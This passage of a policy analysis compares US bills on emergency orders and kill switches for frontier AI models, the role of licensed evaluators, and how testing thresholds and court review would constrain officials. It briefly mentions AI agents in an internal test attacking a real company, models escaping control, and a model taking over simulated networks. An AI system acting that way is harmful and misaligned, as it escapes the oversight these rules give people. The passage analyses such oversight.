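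The override would be hard for Congress to use. Since 1983, when the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", Congress has been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Overcoming a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would still need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. An order that ended automatically unless Congress extended it would give Congress much more say.

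The FRONTIER Act comes closest to putting such safeguards into law. Its emergency orders apply to an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes without real human oversight, or escaping control. An order would work like this:

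1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. A provisional order then takes effect for up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show the developer the evidence and carries the burden of proof.
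3. A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. Each order would also have to state what would end it.

Under these rules Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic far more than verbal evidence. But apart from challenges to the act's constitutionality, no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and a provisional order of that length could end without any judge considering whether it was justified. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary had picked, would conduct the hearing.

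The bill's best protection is a clause that makes these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, "including the President", to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. However, Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A later Secretary could do the same to avoid the new procedure, unless a court found that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason. The Center for American Progress's wording would close this loophole.

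The act would also give officials powers they don't clearly have now. An order could suspend a model's development or its use inside the company, and could single out particular people or purposes. Willfully violating an order could lead to ten years in prison. Officials could delay a release, choose who receives a model and stop development, but they couldn't require a company to build something else.

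*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, describes an arrangement in which the government can see a lot but act only on large events. Developers would have to report four kinds of incident, three of which involve no harm, but the government could issue an order only if there were a threat of catastrophe. This sensibly keeps access to information separate from the power to issue formal orders, but it does much less to limit informal pressure, such as a phone call to a developer. The bill would make an improper restriction unenforceable, but OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 without any enforcement.

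### Shutting down a system after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system, but only after an incident and in proportion to it. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which could describe many ordinary malfunctions.

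A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would have to wait for a second order first. But the orders would have no expiry date, and the Secretary would have no deadline for the required report to Congress.

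The sponsors say the bill answers the Hugging Face attack and the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" (Rep. Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The bill fits neither case well. Researchers who find a way past a model's safeguards don't obviously create a covered incident. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model, but the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). The government could argue that the agents left the test when they attacked a real company, but it would still have to show that the bill covered a model nobody outside OpenAI could buy.

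Neither bill had become law by early December. Representative Ted Lieu's was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will join the Democratic leadership in January, wanted it passed before the old Congress ended. The FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, may proceed without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models.

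She also wants to leave stronger state laws in force, but had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). None of the reported changes concerns emergency orders. Crowell & Moring thinks bipartisan bills are possible, but that their scope and timing are uncertain under a divided government.

Whether state laws survive affects how many government bodies can see what the companies are doing. The original bill would displace frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). In exchange, state attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the reporting rules. A state official from the party out of power in Washington could then check whether the Commerce Department had ignored a warning or exaggerated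 one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Officials might not need to enter the companies if someone trustworthy were already inside. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Unlike a government, a private evaluation group has no army, can't restrict exports and doesn't break into foreign networks.

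The pledges build on METR's work earlier in the year, when it queried four companies' internal models. The separate White House accord sets a clearer deadline, the end of December, but the outside auditors it calls for may see much less than an evaluator who works beside a company's researchers. A company can also withdraw access it has given voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it left the British institute out of testing Mythos 5.1.

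If a confidentiality agreement covers an alarming finding, a voluntary evaluator can press the company to act, or resign, but may not be free to warn anyone else. A duty to report such findings to the government would solve that problem, but it would also involve officials again.

The FRONTIER Act would create such a duty for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed evaluator, whose work would also cover internal models. At least every six months, the evaluator would report its findings to the government and the company at the same time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary for a possible emergency order.

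The evaluator would then be much less of a buffer between the company and the state. Officials could order an extra assessment at any time. They could also ask for the unredacted report and its "supporting materials", which might include transcripts of a model breaking into a network. An agency could obtain the attack code without ever having had access to the model, and the bill sets no limit on using it. A better rule for this purpose would require the evaluator to report the danger and the evidence needed to judge it, but leave working exploits out of the report unless someone needed them to repair the flaw.

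The government would also have power over the evaluators. It would license them, and would have to revoke a licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. Evaluators will therefore tend to report doubtful cases, which may be good for safety but means more referrals to an official who can shut a model down. But because the companies would choose and hire them, evaluators would also have a reason to report fewer such cases. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report every year on whether the evaluators remain independent of the industry.

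### One finding under two arrangements

In the previous section's example, an internal model took over a simulated company network in four of ten attempts. Suppose its developer plans to start selling it in three months.

In the first arrangement, a security agency runs the test and keeps the pass mark secret, roughly as the June order allows. The agency designates the model as covered and the developer learns of the designation, but perhaps not the score, because the order lets officials share assessments "as appropriate". An official then asks the company to wait two more months and to remove two firms from its list of early users. The company doesn't know the pass mark, so it can't offer a fix that would resolve the official's concern, and the order gives it no right to sue. The agency also has records of four successful attacks and may want to use the model itself.

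In the second arrangement, a civilian tester has published a rule that a model that succeeds in at least three of ten attempts must have certain safeguards before release. Only the simulated networks are secret. The tester sends the developer the score in writing, keeps the transcripts away from intelligence agencies and deletes them after any appeal. If the developer disputes the result, another accredited tester repeats the test. If the developer refuses to add the safeguards, the tester can ask the Commerce Secretary for a temporary order that a court can review.

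| Degree of control | Secret threshold at a security agency | Civilian tester with public rules |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Yes, and the agency can reuse what it sees | Yes, for the test only |
| Advising | Yes, in private | Yes, in writing |
| Delaying release | For as long as the developer is afraid to refuse | Until the safeguards are in place, or by a temporary order |
| Choosing recipients | Yes, jointly with the developer | Only as part of an order |
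| Requiring use | Not by this arrangement, but the agency can ask | No |
| Directing development | By informal request | Only to require the published safeguards |
| Owning | No | No |

If a developer can appeal by demanding a second test, it would be better to combine the results of the two tests than to require the model to reach the mark in both. With a mark of three successes in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20% would reach it about 32% of the time in one test, but only about 10% of the time in both. Requiring both, however, would raise the chance that a more dangerous model, with a true success rate of 40%, falls outside the rule from about 17% to about 31%. If the tests were combined and the mark set at six successes in twenty attempts, the safer model would reach it about 20% of the time, and the more dangerous one would fall outside the rule only about 13% of the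 time.

Some developers might still prefer the first arrangement. OpenAI's informal delay of GPT-5.6 ended after twelve days, and a formal process could easily take longer. A public pass mark also gives a company a reason to stop improving its safeguards once the model scores two. The second arrangement is safer for a company that officials dislike, because they must apply the same rule to it and its rivals.

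### Where the rules give way

The second arrangement restrains officials only if they can't bypass it. A president could invoke emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act for a reason other than a catastrophe. Even if he plainly violated the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, the company would have to challenge him in court while its model stayed offline.

Congress can also remove its own protections. In March 1942 it suspended the confidentiality of census records as a war measure, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. They had answered the 1940 census under a promise of secrecy. A rule that makes testers delete transcripts is therefore safer than one that only restricts their use, because officials can't use deleted transcripts even if Congress lifts the restrictions in a later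 emergency.

Courts may not limit officials much either. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, which leaves the Secretary broad discretion. If the crucial evidence were in a classified annex, the judge would depend heavily on the agency's explanation of it. Challenges to an order under either bill would go to courts in Washington, and in Anthropic's supply-chain cases, the appeals court there required much less proof from the government than the court in San Francisco did.

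Removing the overseer's power to block releases can weaken oversight. OpenAI's plan gives CAISI a deadline but no such power. Khan concludes that it would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. She also worries about vague terms, because four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody has settled which incidents are serious enough to report.

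A tester that can't block a release can still embarrass a company by publishing the results. CAISI reportedly lost even that ability in June, when officials told it to stop publishing its evaluations. Anthropic's proposal would give the government a power it could misuse, but it would also prevent developers from just waiting for the deadline to pass.
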